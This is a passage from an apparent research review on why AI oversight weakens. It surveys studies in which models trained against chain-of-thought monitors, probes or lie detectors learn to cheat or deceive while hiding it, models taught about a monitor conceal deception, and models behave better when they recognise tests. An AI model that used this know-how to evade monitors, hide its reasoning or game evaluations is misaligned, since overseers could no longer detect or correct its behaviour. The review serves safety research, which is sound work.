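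Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only as a filter on finished solutions, which is close to the selection that MacDermott recommends for whole models. The model produced solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the penalized model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalized model under this filter, and it cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating began to rise quickly among the penalized model's accepted solutions, while it stayed low among the unpenalized model's. By the middle of training, however, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalized model's solutions.

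In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report the same sequence in a much smaller model, the open Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on short Python problems with two visible tests and a hidden third one, using another copy of the model as the CoT monitor. Under the monitor's penalty, cheating fell for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps and then returned, while the monitor's accuracy dropped. Stopping around step 400 would have produced a model that cheated less, but a developer would need the true cheating rate to find that point, and would have little need for the monitor if that rate were available for every task.

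Reading the reasoning doesn't reveal the turning point either. Anwar and colleagues had another model grade how easy the final models' reasoning was to follow, on a scale from 0 to 4, and every model scored above 3.9. A second grade measured how completely the reasoning explained the answer. On the Python problems, it was 0.8 without the monitor's penalty and 1.7 with it, even though the penalized model's reasoning misled the monitor more. Clear and apparently thorough reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a monitor still works.

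When a detector is part of the training reward, a low score is not good evidence that the model isn't cheating. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), a probe that had been part of the reward gave its lowest score while the model was cheating in every training run.

### Losses without a penalty

A detector can lose power even when the model is not trained against it. Anwar and colleagues used two other tasks: solving difficult math problems with a faulty grader, and translating mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, where any statement with valid syntax earned the reward. On both, the CoT monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when its verdict did not affect the reward. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on flawed rewards in three tasks, where the monitor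 flagged only 18% of the cheating attempts on average.

Such losses don't count as adaptation, because the detector didn't cause them. Adaptation is the difference in detection rate between a penalized model and one trained on the same flawed reward without the penalty. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, this difference is nearly the whole detection rate, since the monitor caught almost everything without the penalty. On the math and Lean tasks, only the further drop under the penalty counts as adaptation.

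Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast. A coding agent has to find the right files and edit them, so planning the cheat in words helps it. The faulty math grader accepted wrong answers that take no reasoning to produce. Reasoning about the math cheat was habitual, in the sense used earlier, and ordinary training was enough to remove that reasoning.

Information theory puts a limit on what any CoT monitor can do once the reasoning has become uninformative. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought and *Y* the fact of whether the output cheats. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) measures how much reading *Z* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who has already seen the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

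accuracy gained by reading the chain of thought ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

If the reasoning carries *I* = 0.02 nats of information about cheating, even a perfect monitor can be at most 20 percentage points more accurate than one that reads only the prompt. A large *I* doesn't guarantee that an actual monitor will be more accurate, because the monitor may fail to use the information.

During training with the penalty, the monitor's accuracy closely tracked how much information the reasoning carried about the whole output on the Python and math problems (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.87), but not on the Lean task (about zero). When the reward included this information, the monitor stayed accurate on the Python and math problems despite the penalty, and cheating disappeared or never developed. On the Lean task, cheating fell but didn't stop.

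Some rewards for the reasoning text do not damage a monitor. In the Google DeepMind study *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) ask whether any text could both score well and honestly describe the steps the task requires. If no such text exists, the reward for the text conflicts with the reward for the task. One example is a penalty for mentioning a cheat that the task rewards. A reward for writing in capital letters creates no conflict, because a model can describe its cheat in capitals. Rewarding correct intermediate steps can even help, since sound reasoning also improves the answer.

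Kaufmann and colleagues classified several rewards in this way before training models on two tasks, which were inserting backdoors into code and tracking coin flips. Monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Even a length penalty can conflict with a task. In the coin-flip task, it led models to use abbreviations too ambiguous for a monitor to interpret. The classification assumes that the model does its important reasoning in the chain of thought, so it doesn't predict losses of monitorability like those on the math problems, where no one rewarded or penalized the reasoning.

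### Penalties on the output alone

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, shows that penalizing only what a model finally says or does, in order to leave its reasoning alone, can still change that reasoning. The researchers call this effect feedback spillover, and it occurs in two ways.

The first exists because the model uses the same parameters to write its reasoning and its answer, so training it to avoid a subject in the answer can make it avoid that subject everywhere. The second exists because the model writes its reasoning first, and reasoning that never mentions a cheat is more likely to lead to an answer that doesn't mention it either. Such answers escape the penalty, and the training algorithm reinforces the reasoning that came before them.

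Using one model for the reasoning and another for the answer ("mind and face") blocks the first route. "Reward targeting" blocks the second by removing the part of the training update that reinforces reasoning because it led to a safe-looking answer. The researchers tested both mitigations in three settings and averaged ten runs for each result.

| Setting and model | What the output penalty discouraged | Result with both mitigations |
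|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with access to the answer checker (Qwen3-8B) | Mentioning the checker or its code | No spillover, high reward |
| Factoring a derivative (Qwen-14B) | Writing out the full derivative | Most of it returned to the reasoning, same reward |
| Questions with a hint (Qwen3-4B) | Mentioning the hint | Mentions about as frequent as without a penalty, but reward near zero |

In all three settings, the penalty alone made the discouraged content rarer in the reasoning. The puzzle and the hint questions clearly show obfuscation, because the model could succeed reliably only by using the answer it wasn't supposed to mention. A reader pointed out that in the derivative task, writing the full derivative was itself the penalized behavior, so if it was missing from the reasoning, the model had stopped doing it. The researchers agreed that this task shows a change in reasoning, not obfuscation.

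The mitigations worked less well than one would expect from the abstract, which claims better monitorability and task performance. On the hint questions, using both together restored the evidence, but the model earned almost no reward. Using either one alone also preserved the evidence, with a smaller loss of reward.

Obfuscation may reduce a model's performance less when the model trains for longer. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* describes an earlier version of the puzzle, in which penalized models solved 11 percentage points fewer puzzles than unpenalized ones after 10,000 attempts. By then, a judge's score for how much the reasoning discussed the checker's code had fallen from about 0.32 to 0.13. In a single run four times as long, the score fell to 0.05 and the model solved 87% of puzzles, compared with an average of 83% in the shorter penalized runs.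 One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that part of the early performance loss was temporary and occurred because the models were still learning.

Penalties on outputs matter more in practice than direct penalties on reasoning, because developers routinely train models to give acceptable answers, while OpenAI, for one, tries to avoid strong pressure on the chain of thought (CoT). The effects of output penalties can spill over into the reasoning, so a CoT monitor can lose power as the model adapts even if the monitor's verdict was never part of the reward.

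### Obfuscation on tasks outside the training set

*Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B would obfuscate only on the tasks they had trained on, in which case a developer could still trust the monitor on other tasks. The experiments used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with a different kind of extra information that the model was told to ignore: a leaked grading score, a user's opinion, a leaked set of code tests, or a benefit to the user from a morally wrong choice. The models were rewarded for choosing the answer that this information favored, and a second language model penalized any admission of having used it.

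Each model trained on three of the four sets and 800 ordinary questions, leaving the fourth set for testing. A fifth set, never used in training, contained users' false and dangerous medical beliefs. On the training tasks, the models cheated at nearly the maximum rate, and the chain-of-thought monitor flagged almost none of the cheating.

On the new tasks, including the medical questions, cheating also rose during training while signs of it vanished from the reasoning. Penalizing only the summary shown to the user had a similar effect, so spillover from the output can reach new tasks too. One model trained with this penalty agreed with a user that essential oils were the right treatment for a burn, after its reasoning expressed implausible uncertainty about basic first aid.

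It is less clear how reliably this happens. Mitrani and colleagues trained four runs with different random seeds, but their published graphs show the clearest examples of transfer, which is a small case of the selection bias described earlier. In another check, they placed the extra information in ordinary prose instead of between the markers used in training. The larger model's obfuscation still carried over to two of the four left-out tasks, but less strongly, and it did not clearly carry over to the other two. Some of what the models learned may therefore depend on the format of the training questions.

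The experiment also gave the models little reason to become honest, because using the forbidden information earned the task reward. The results show that obfuscation can spread once a model has learned it, but it should be less common when a developer's tasks reward honest solutions.

### When training against a probe produces honesty

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a setup more favorable to honesty. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a true and a false answer that could be checked against information in the prompt. A probe served as the lie detector. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, a lie that the probe missed earned 2, and a lie that it caught earned −1. The probe affected the model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, only indirectly, by influencing which answers counted as preferred. A separate reward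 model learned to predict those preferences.

If the detection rate is *d*, the average lie is worth

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*.

This is less than 1 whenever *d* exceeds one third, so above that rate a model that couldn't change how often the probe caught it should tell the truth. But models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers to each question, lied in more than 85% of cases when the probe's original detection rate was below about 70%. One model trained against a probe with a 57% detection rate lied 93% of the time. If the probe had kept catching 57% of its lies, the average lie would have earned only 0.29, but lying earned more than telling the truth because the model had found lies that the probe missed.

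The models mostly stayed honest when the detection rate was above 90%. Cundy and Gleave suggest that this is partly because there were then too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common. But the probe caught more lies only at higher false-alarm rates: about 68% of lies at a rate of 0.1%, 91% at 1%, and more than 99% only above 10%.

The training method mattered as much as the detector. DPO, which trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, kept the lying rate below 25% at realistic detection rates. The model generates no answers of its own during this training, so it can't try out lies and repeat the ones that succeed.

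The third factor is how far training may move the model from its starting point. To limit this movement, developers often subtract β times the KL divergence between the trained and starting models from the reward. The policy that maximizes the result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by *e*^(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. An undetected lie earns 1 more reward than a truthful answer, so the odds of the lie against the truthful answer grow by a factor of *e*^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 7 for β = 0.5. A model that starts with one undetected lie for every 20 truthful answers would end up lying almost always at β = 0.1 and about 27% of the time at β = 0.5. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the real reward model did not sharply separate caught lies from missed ones. As predicted, in the experiment with a probe that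 caught about 70% of lies, lying approached zero as β rose and reached about 90% when β was below 0.05.

Even the model that lied 93% of the time gave many answers that scored well above truthful ones, though most scored just low enough to avoid a flag. A lower threshold would have caught many of these answers but also caused more false alarms, as in the worked example at the start.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) studied the question in a more natural setting, a coding environment where models begin to cheat on the tests without anyone directly rewarding harmful output. The paper distinguishes three outcomes of training against a deception probe. The model may stay honest. It may produce deceptive text while its activations no longer trigger the probe, which the paper calls *obfuscated activations*. Or it may rewrite its deceptive text in a way that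 gets past the probe, which the paper calls an *obfuscated policy*.

The two kinds of obfuscation had different causes. During reinforcement learning, the model's activations drifted away from what the probe had learned, whether or not the probe was part of the reward. This loss of detection power is closer to the concept drift seen in malware detectors than to adaptation. The penalty encouraged only the other kind of obfuscation, in which the model changed what it wrote.

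Taufeeque and colleagues show that this follows from how policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, update a model. The algorithm treats the reward for each answer as a fixed number, even if a probe computed it from activations that depend on the model's own parameters. The update therefore makes text that happens to get a low probe score more likely, but has no term that directly lowers the score of a given text. The lies that Cundy and Gleave's models learned must also have gotten low scores because of their text, since the probe read each answer through the original model's activations, which training couldn't change.

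The conditions for honesty were similar in both studies. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a large enough detector penalty combined with a strong enough KL penalty could produce honest models. The KL penalty discourages unusual text but doesn't by itself make honesty the best option. Adding the detector penalty does, because it discourages ordinary lies.

A larger penalty can't compensate for a detector with predictable gaps. For example, one monitor might catch 90% of cheating but always miss the kind that makes up the other 10%, while a second monitor misses 30% of all cheating at random. Before training, the first monitor is better. Once the model cheats only in the way the first monitor misses, that monitor catches nothing, while the second still catches 70%.

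*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports experiments in which Qwen3-4B models consistently learned to cheat despite penalties from a simple probe or a language-model judge. Simulated monitors that were less accurate, but whose errors were unrelated to the model's behavior, worked better. Compared with before training, the model ended up only slightly better at the real task with the judge and slightly worse with the probes. A detector's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will keep working once it is part of the reward, and what its errors have in common matters more.

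### Does the loss extend to other detectors?

A detector that uses different evidence can keep working after a CoT monitor has failed. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, open models learned to cheat without alerting a CoT monitor, both on Python problems that had an honest solution and on a puzzle that they could solve only by cheating. Probes that read the models' activations from the reasoning part of the text still detected the cheating at a high rate.

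This agrees with the prediction that training should weaken a held-out detector less if it uses different evidence. However, the probes were not part of the reward, so the result doesn't show that they would still work if a model were trained against them, and the experiments described above suggest that simple probes often don't. The false-alarm rate also matters, because in a puzzle where every rewarded attempt is a cheat, a probe that flags everything would have a perfect detection rate.

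The model's actions are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues note that such simple cheats could go undetected only because their monitor had no access to those actions. Anyone who looked at the edited test files could have found the cheating, and the researchers in effect counted it that way.

Detectors that use similar evidence tend to fail together. In the spillover from output to reasoning, for example, the CoT monitor lost power even though only the output detector had affected the reward. For probes, the best comparison is in Wehner and Fritz's *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025). They trained the small model Gemma-3-1B to give fewer toxic answers, using DPO with preferences chosen either by a text classifier or by probes. They then measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, held-out probes, and new probes trained on the finished model.

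| Preferences chosen by | Toxic answers | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three methods reduced toxic answers from the original model's rate of 23%. Surprisingly, the probes lost the most power when training used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by their probe scores rewards the model for keeping the features that probes use. The evidence for this is weak because each row is a single training run and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts. As toxic answers become rarer, there are also fewer examples for training a new probe, which might explain why the new probes did worst in the first row.

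Wehner and Fritz also tried a method that sends the training signal directly through the probe, so that the model can change its activations without changing its text. The probes used in training had an AUROC between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning. New probes scored between 0.957 and 0.973, about as well as new probes after ordinary fine-tuning. So the small loss was mostly specific to the old probes, and the evidence was still in the activations. But the method also had little effect on the model's behavior, lowering the share of toxic answers only from 38% to 35%.

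Probe design may also matter. Wehner and Fritz summarize research by Gupta and Jenner in which models trained with reinforcement learning came to evade standard linear probes, but not probes that use attention or respond to the highest-scoring token. One possible reason is that averaging over all tokens can make a probe miss a strong signal in a few of them.

### From small models to large ones

Most of these models have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and most of the cheating was designed to be easy for the models to find. Anwar and colleagues first showed their model examples of cheating on the Python problems, and the puzzle with the answer checker was impossible to solve honestly. A commenter on the puzzle experiment objected that its penalty was about as close to penalizing the reasoning as an output penalty can be. These choices probably make obfuscation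 more common than it would be in ordinary training. Models sometimes learn to cheat with less help. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to cheat within 80 to 100 steps in every observed run and then cheated in 79% of test cases. Baker and colleagues used tasks from OpenAI's own training environments, although they made cheating easier by letting the model edit the tests.

The cheats were also simple enough to carry out with little written reasoning. A long sabotage plan should be harder to keep out of the text. Kaufmann and colleagues found conflicting rewards much harder to optimize than other rewards, and their models stopped reasoning transparently only under strong pressure. This difficulty may explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation even though it would have earned more reward. It also means a short experiment can miss obfuscation that a developer's longer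 training run would produce.

Larger models could be easier or harder to keep honest when trained against a detector. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend across models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their lie detector was more accurate on larger models, with an AUROC of 0.981 on the smallest and 0.995 on one with 70 billion parameters. But when they simulated a more capable model by giving the 8-billion-parameter model a more accurate reward model, the detection rate needed to keep it honest rose from about 60% to about 75%.

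## What changes when models know about monitors and tests

A trader who reads about a market anomaly acts on the information without being pushed by a penalty. The closest parallel in AI is a model that knows about a detector whose verdicts have never affected its reward. If the detector then catches a smaller share of misbehavior, training against the detector can't be the reason.

A model can learn about monitors and tests from its training documents, the prompt or the test itself. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen papers and blog posts about monitoring, and it carries what it learned into every task. A sentence in the prompt affects only one task, and researchers can delete it and run the task again. Clues in a test are harder to control, because the model infers that the work isn't real from small details, such as an implausible company name or a password that is too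 easy to find. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns that inconsistent data and tool responses can also reveal a test.

Learning about a monitor or test from training documents most resembles what happens when its details are published, but researchers can't remove that knowledge from a finished model to see what changes. Instead, they add it through synthetic document fine-tuning, which means generating many made-up texts that treat a claim as fact and training the model further on them. Putting the claim in the prompt would be easier, but the model might then suspect a test. A Chinese news article, 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI chose documents for this reason in a joint study.

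### Documents about a monitor

In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels used such documents to teach eight language models about a CoT monitor. They first fine-tuned each model on documents that taught it a bad behavior, such as hiding known product defects from users. They then trained one version of each model on more documents about the behavior, and another on documents about a monitor that flags signs of the behavior and the shutdown that follows a flag. They used the same number of documents for both versions, and none of the documents contained examples of reasoning.

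On the product-defect task, deception that escaped the monitor became more common in all eight models. The results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, are enough to calculate the detection rate.

| Share of all responses | Without monitor documents | With monitor documents |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and flagged | 44.7% | 12.0% |
| Deceptive and not flagged | 1.7% | 25.7% |
| Deceptive in total | 46.4% | 37.7% |
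| Detection rate | 96% | 32% |

After the model read about the monitor, it deceived users somewhat less often, but the monitor's detection rate fell by two-thirds. In the scenarios that contained a defect to hide, about half of the total, undetected deception rose from 3.1% to 50.9%.

The version of the model that knew about the monitor deceived users in only 16.6% of responses when the researchers turned its reasoning off, so its written reasoning must have helped it deceive. But the incriminating content was mostly gone from that reasoning. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought could have come from a scenario without a defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of chains of thought from the version without monitor documents and 38.4% from the version with them. The model often deliberated in general terms about what to share with the user instead of mentioning the defect.

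The models were less able to hide their misbehavior in a harder task, where they had to construct a complete command to steal login credentials in the course of other work. The monitor's detection fell by 7.4% on the turns in which gpt-oss-120b carried out the theft and by 22.5% on the other turns (both figures are probably percentage points). Models from the Kimi K2 family showed a similar contrast.

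The distinction between necessary and habitual reasoning predicts this result, since the model can drop a remark about the planned theft more easily than the reasoning it needs to build the command. The larger loss on the other turns still matters, because a remark on an earlier turn may be the only warning in time to prevent the theft.

How much a monitor lost also depended on the model. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning text, such as to reason in the third person. Across the eight models, it had a correlation of 0.80 with the fall in detection (*p* = 0.017). With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.96. The correlation rose to 0.90 when Haskins and colleagues left out instructions about surface details such as letter case, but if they chose this subset after seeing the results, the higher figure may be partly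 luck. More capable models could also be better both at following such instructions and at evading monitors, without one ability causing the other. Knowing about a monitor may itself raise controllability, since OpenAI found a slight increase when it told models that a monitor was reading their reasoning.

Knowing about a monitor also helps a model adapt faster to a penalty. In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b practiced coding problems on which it could cheat by rewriting the tests, and it lost reward if a CoT monitor detected the cheating. Averaged over five runs of 150 steps, the versions given information about the monitor learned to cheat undetected roughly 40% faster than the controls, although both started at similar rates.

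A reader of the study suggested a more innocent explanation. The scenario's instructions told the model not to confirm internal information to outsiders. A model that has learned that someone outside reads its reasoning might apply the same rule there, without intending to deceive the monitor. The study did not measure the model's activations, which could show whether it was still using the information about the defect. The monitor misses the deception either way, but the explanation matters for predicting other cases, because a model that follows a confidentiality rule should reason openly again when no such rule applies.

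Haskins and colleagues raise another simple possibility, that the models learned from the documents to avoid certain concepts without reasoning about the monitor at all. They also used a simpler monitor than a leading developer would, and their documents gave the models information in a far more concentrated form than ordinary training data does. They therefore claim only that the result can happen, not that it is likely in today's models.

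Models seem to find it harder to disguise their activations than their text. *Out of Context Obfuscation* trained three open models to conceal adverse findings in reports on drug trials, then taught them facts about a fictitious system that monitors activations. A lie-detection probe caught fewer of the lies only if the models had both learned a specific way to evade it and been given a strong incentive to do so. In the CoT experiments, by contrast, the models needed no instructions for evasion. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. Still, a probe probably loses little when a model merely learns that it exists, whereas publishing exactly how a particular probe fails is dangerous.

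What a model knows can also change whether it misbehaves, instead of changing the evidence it leaves. In a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, two copies of a model read contradictory documents about what the grader rewards in training. In one set, the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finished tasks, even when the model lied. In the other, the leaders valued finished tasks but the grader rewarded honesty. Both copies then took the same test, in which the model promised a supervisor not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish the job. 钛媒体 reports that a late training version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise in 87% of cases after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and in 9% after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this would look honest in any test it believed was measuring honesty.

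### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. The simplest measure is the number of transcripts in which the model says, in its reasoning or its answer, that it suspects a test. This count is a lower bound, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites evidence that models without a written chain of thought voice suspicion in fewer than 1% of cases, although their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware.

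Researchers can avoid this problem by showing a model a transcript and asking how likely it is to come from a test. Across 12 models and 13 sets of tests, *EvalDetectBench* found an AUROC above 0.75. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, found values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. But a model that answers correctly when asked might never have considered the question on its own. Direct questions therefore measure whether a model can recognize a test, not how often it shows that ability unprompted, which stated suspicion measures.

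Researchers can also train a probe to distinguish a model's activations on test prompts from those on real prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and reached an AUROC above 0.7 in all of them, using each model's best layer. Such a probe shows that the activations differ, but not that the model uses the difference. Test prompts also tend to differ from real ones in style and subject, and the probe may be detecting only those differences.

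Even an AUROC of 0.75 could matter. A model might misbehave only when it classifies a task as real work, with a threshold strict enough that it mistakes only 1% of tests for real work. Under the normal distributions of the earlier worked example, the AUROC then determines what share of real work the model would correctly identify.

| AUROC | Tests mistaken for real work | Real work recognized as real |
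|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.83 | 1% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 50% |

Even at 0.75, this model would misbehave about nine times as often in real use as in tests, and at 0.95, about fifty times as often. This is a worst case, because it assumes the model deliberately waits for a safe moment. But it shows that a test can lose most of its power long before models recognize tests reliably.

### How common it has become

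Models' stated suspicion that they are being tested has grown quickly. In the November 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, put the rate at 1% to 2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6% for experimental models that had gone through more reinforcement learning. Some models searched their working folders for the grading program. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had risen within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

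Anthropic also looks for signs that a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so. An investigator with tools for interpreting activations reviews each transcript from the company's automated behavior tests, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

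| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

An older figure is hard to compare with this series. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Considering the possibility is a weaker criterion than letting it affect a choice, so either the increase since then is larger than the percentages suggest or the newer method detects more. Stated suspicion can also mislead. According to the same summary, Mythos Preview voiced suspicion about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mainly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

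The shares also don't show how awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, which is what a developer most needs to know. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. A choice that awareness affected could be a refusal to do harm or just an added remark that the scenario looks artificial.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of an article in The Decoder. Static tests are now only one of OpenAI's checks. It also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses automated agents to search for misbehavior.

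Models can become more aware of tests and oversight without safety training. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models had come to reason more about both during capabilities training, which aims at skills rather than safe behavior. In this report's terms, the growing ability to recognize tests is therefore a result of greater capability, and only the change in behavior that follows recognition is adaptation.

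### When awareness changes behavior

To measure that change, researchers have to alter what the model believes while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering, which means weakening or strengthening a chosen pattern in a model's activations while it works. The researchers picked patterns that had grown stronger during alignment training, many of which had to do with fakery, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Hobbhahn describes how the model voiced less suspicion and misbehaved more when they weakened that pattern. More generally, he reports that removing evaluation awareness increases covert misbehavior and that adding awareness reduces it.

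Steering is imprecise, however. A pattern that responds to suspicious content could also help a model recognize real fraud, and a model without it might behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Changing a model's beliefs by training it on documents is more precise. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers placed models in situations with a cue that nobody was monitoring them, and recorded whether the models, in their reasoning, accepted the cue or suspected a trap. They then fine-tuned the models on documents meant to lower this suspicion. The figures below are for a simple honesty test.

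| | Kimi K2.6, before | Kimi K2.6, after | gpt-oss-120b, before | gpt-oss-120b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the cue | 12% | 90% | 48% | 67% |
| Misbehaved | 11% | 90% | 9% | 33% |
| Misbehaved, of those that accepted | 92% | 99% | 19% | 49% |

Kimi almost always misbehaved when it believed that nobody was watching, both before and after the documents, but it believed this more often after them. A tester who ran only the original version would have seen 11% misbehavior and missed most of the problem. For gpt-oss-120b, a change in belief can't fully explain the increase, because misbehavior also became more common among the runs in which the model accepted the cue. Perhaps the model had suspected a trap in some of the earlier runs without writing it down. The documents may also have had side effects, since Kimi's misbehavior rose from 3% to 14% after them even when the cue indicated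 that monitoring was on.

The researchers had apparently set up both models to misbehave, Kimi through its prompt and gpt-oss-120b through fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows how much misbehavior can stay hidden when models are suspicious, but not how often released models have misbehavior to hide.

In a quick test of a released model, described in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the start of the prompt for a honeypot, a scenario that tempts a model to cheat. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The test covered a single scenario, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

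OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, November 2026) compared how agents behave in tests and in production when they run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models behaved less safely in the tests than in comparable situations in production. If the models had put on good behavior for the tests, they would have behaved more safely there than in production.

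Hsu and Arnesen think that the models noticed the tests but often misjudged their purpose. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. An experiment supports this explanation. Telling the agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct purpose substantially improved their results, and telling them a wrong one substantially worsened them.

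This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2. The added line announced a test and named agent behavior as the thing measured. A model can use that hint to work out which behavior will score well, much as o3 did with its documents about the grader. If so, the share of transcripts in which a model suspects a test is a poor guide to the size or even the direction of the error in the test result, because the error depends more on what the model thinks the test is for.

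### Whether fixes for red-team findings last

After a red team finds a failure, the developer usually trains the model not to repeat it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the runs of some scenario and training lowers this to 3%. The training may have removed the behavior, or the model may have learned to recognize the scenario and behave well only there. Testing the same behavior in a new scenario can rule out simple memorization, but not the possibility that the model has learned to recognize artificial scenarios in general. In that case, it would also misbehave in 3% of runs of the new scenario, but it would still misbehave 30% of the time in real work.

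Some evidence suggests that models learn to recognize tests. The patterns that Anthropic weakened in Sonnet 4.5 had grown stronger during alignment training, so the training had apparently taught the model to notice fake scenarios as well as to behave better. According to Hobbhahn, weakening these patterns made the model behave more like its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that part of the apparent improvement depended on recognizing the test.

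Comparing the honeypot results with and without the added line gives a rough idea of how large that part can be. With the line, cheating fell by 46 percentage points, from 53% for Fable 5.1 to 7% for Fable 5.2. Without it, cheating fell by 23 points, from 57% to 34%, so a tester who used only the labeled version would have measured twice the improvement.

New tests of the same behavior point in the same direction. On a new collection of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average and hardly at all in most scenarios, while the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task that peralice took from a public benchmark and that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively concludes that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that it has mainly become better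 at not cheating on honeypots. One ordinary task is weak evidence for that. It is also unclear whether Anthropic trained Fable 5.2 on similar honeypots, so the difference may not come from earlier red-team findings.

Other evidence suggests that fixes can carry over to real work. After several incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and built new tests from the failures it had observed. Improving the model on these tests led to safer behavior when it returned to use. Test recognition is unlikely to explain this improvement, because real use is not a test. However, OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring at the same time, and closer supervision may reduce incidents even if the model's tendencies stay the same.

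All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's comparison did worse in tests than in production. If safety training had only taught them to pass tests, they would have done better in tests, so the result is also evidence against that idea. But the comparison only measured how agents respond to warnings and restrictions, and a model might treat other kinds of misbehavior differently.

These results could differ because the tests have different origins. A honeypot presents a temptation that is rarely so tidy in real work, so a model can learn to avoid that temptation without changing its other habits. A test built from a real incident has the length, clutter and incomplete instructions of real work, and the only reliable way to pass it is to behave better. Fixes based on incidents would then last longer than fixes based on invented scenarios. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it,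 because nobody in these studies trained one model on both kinds of test and compared the results.

### Published tests in the training data

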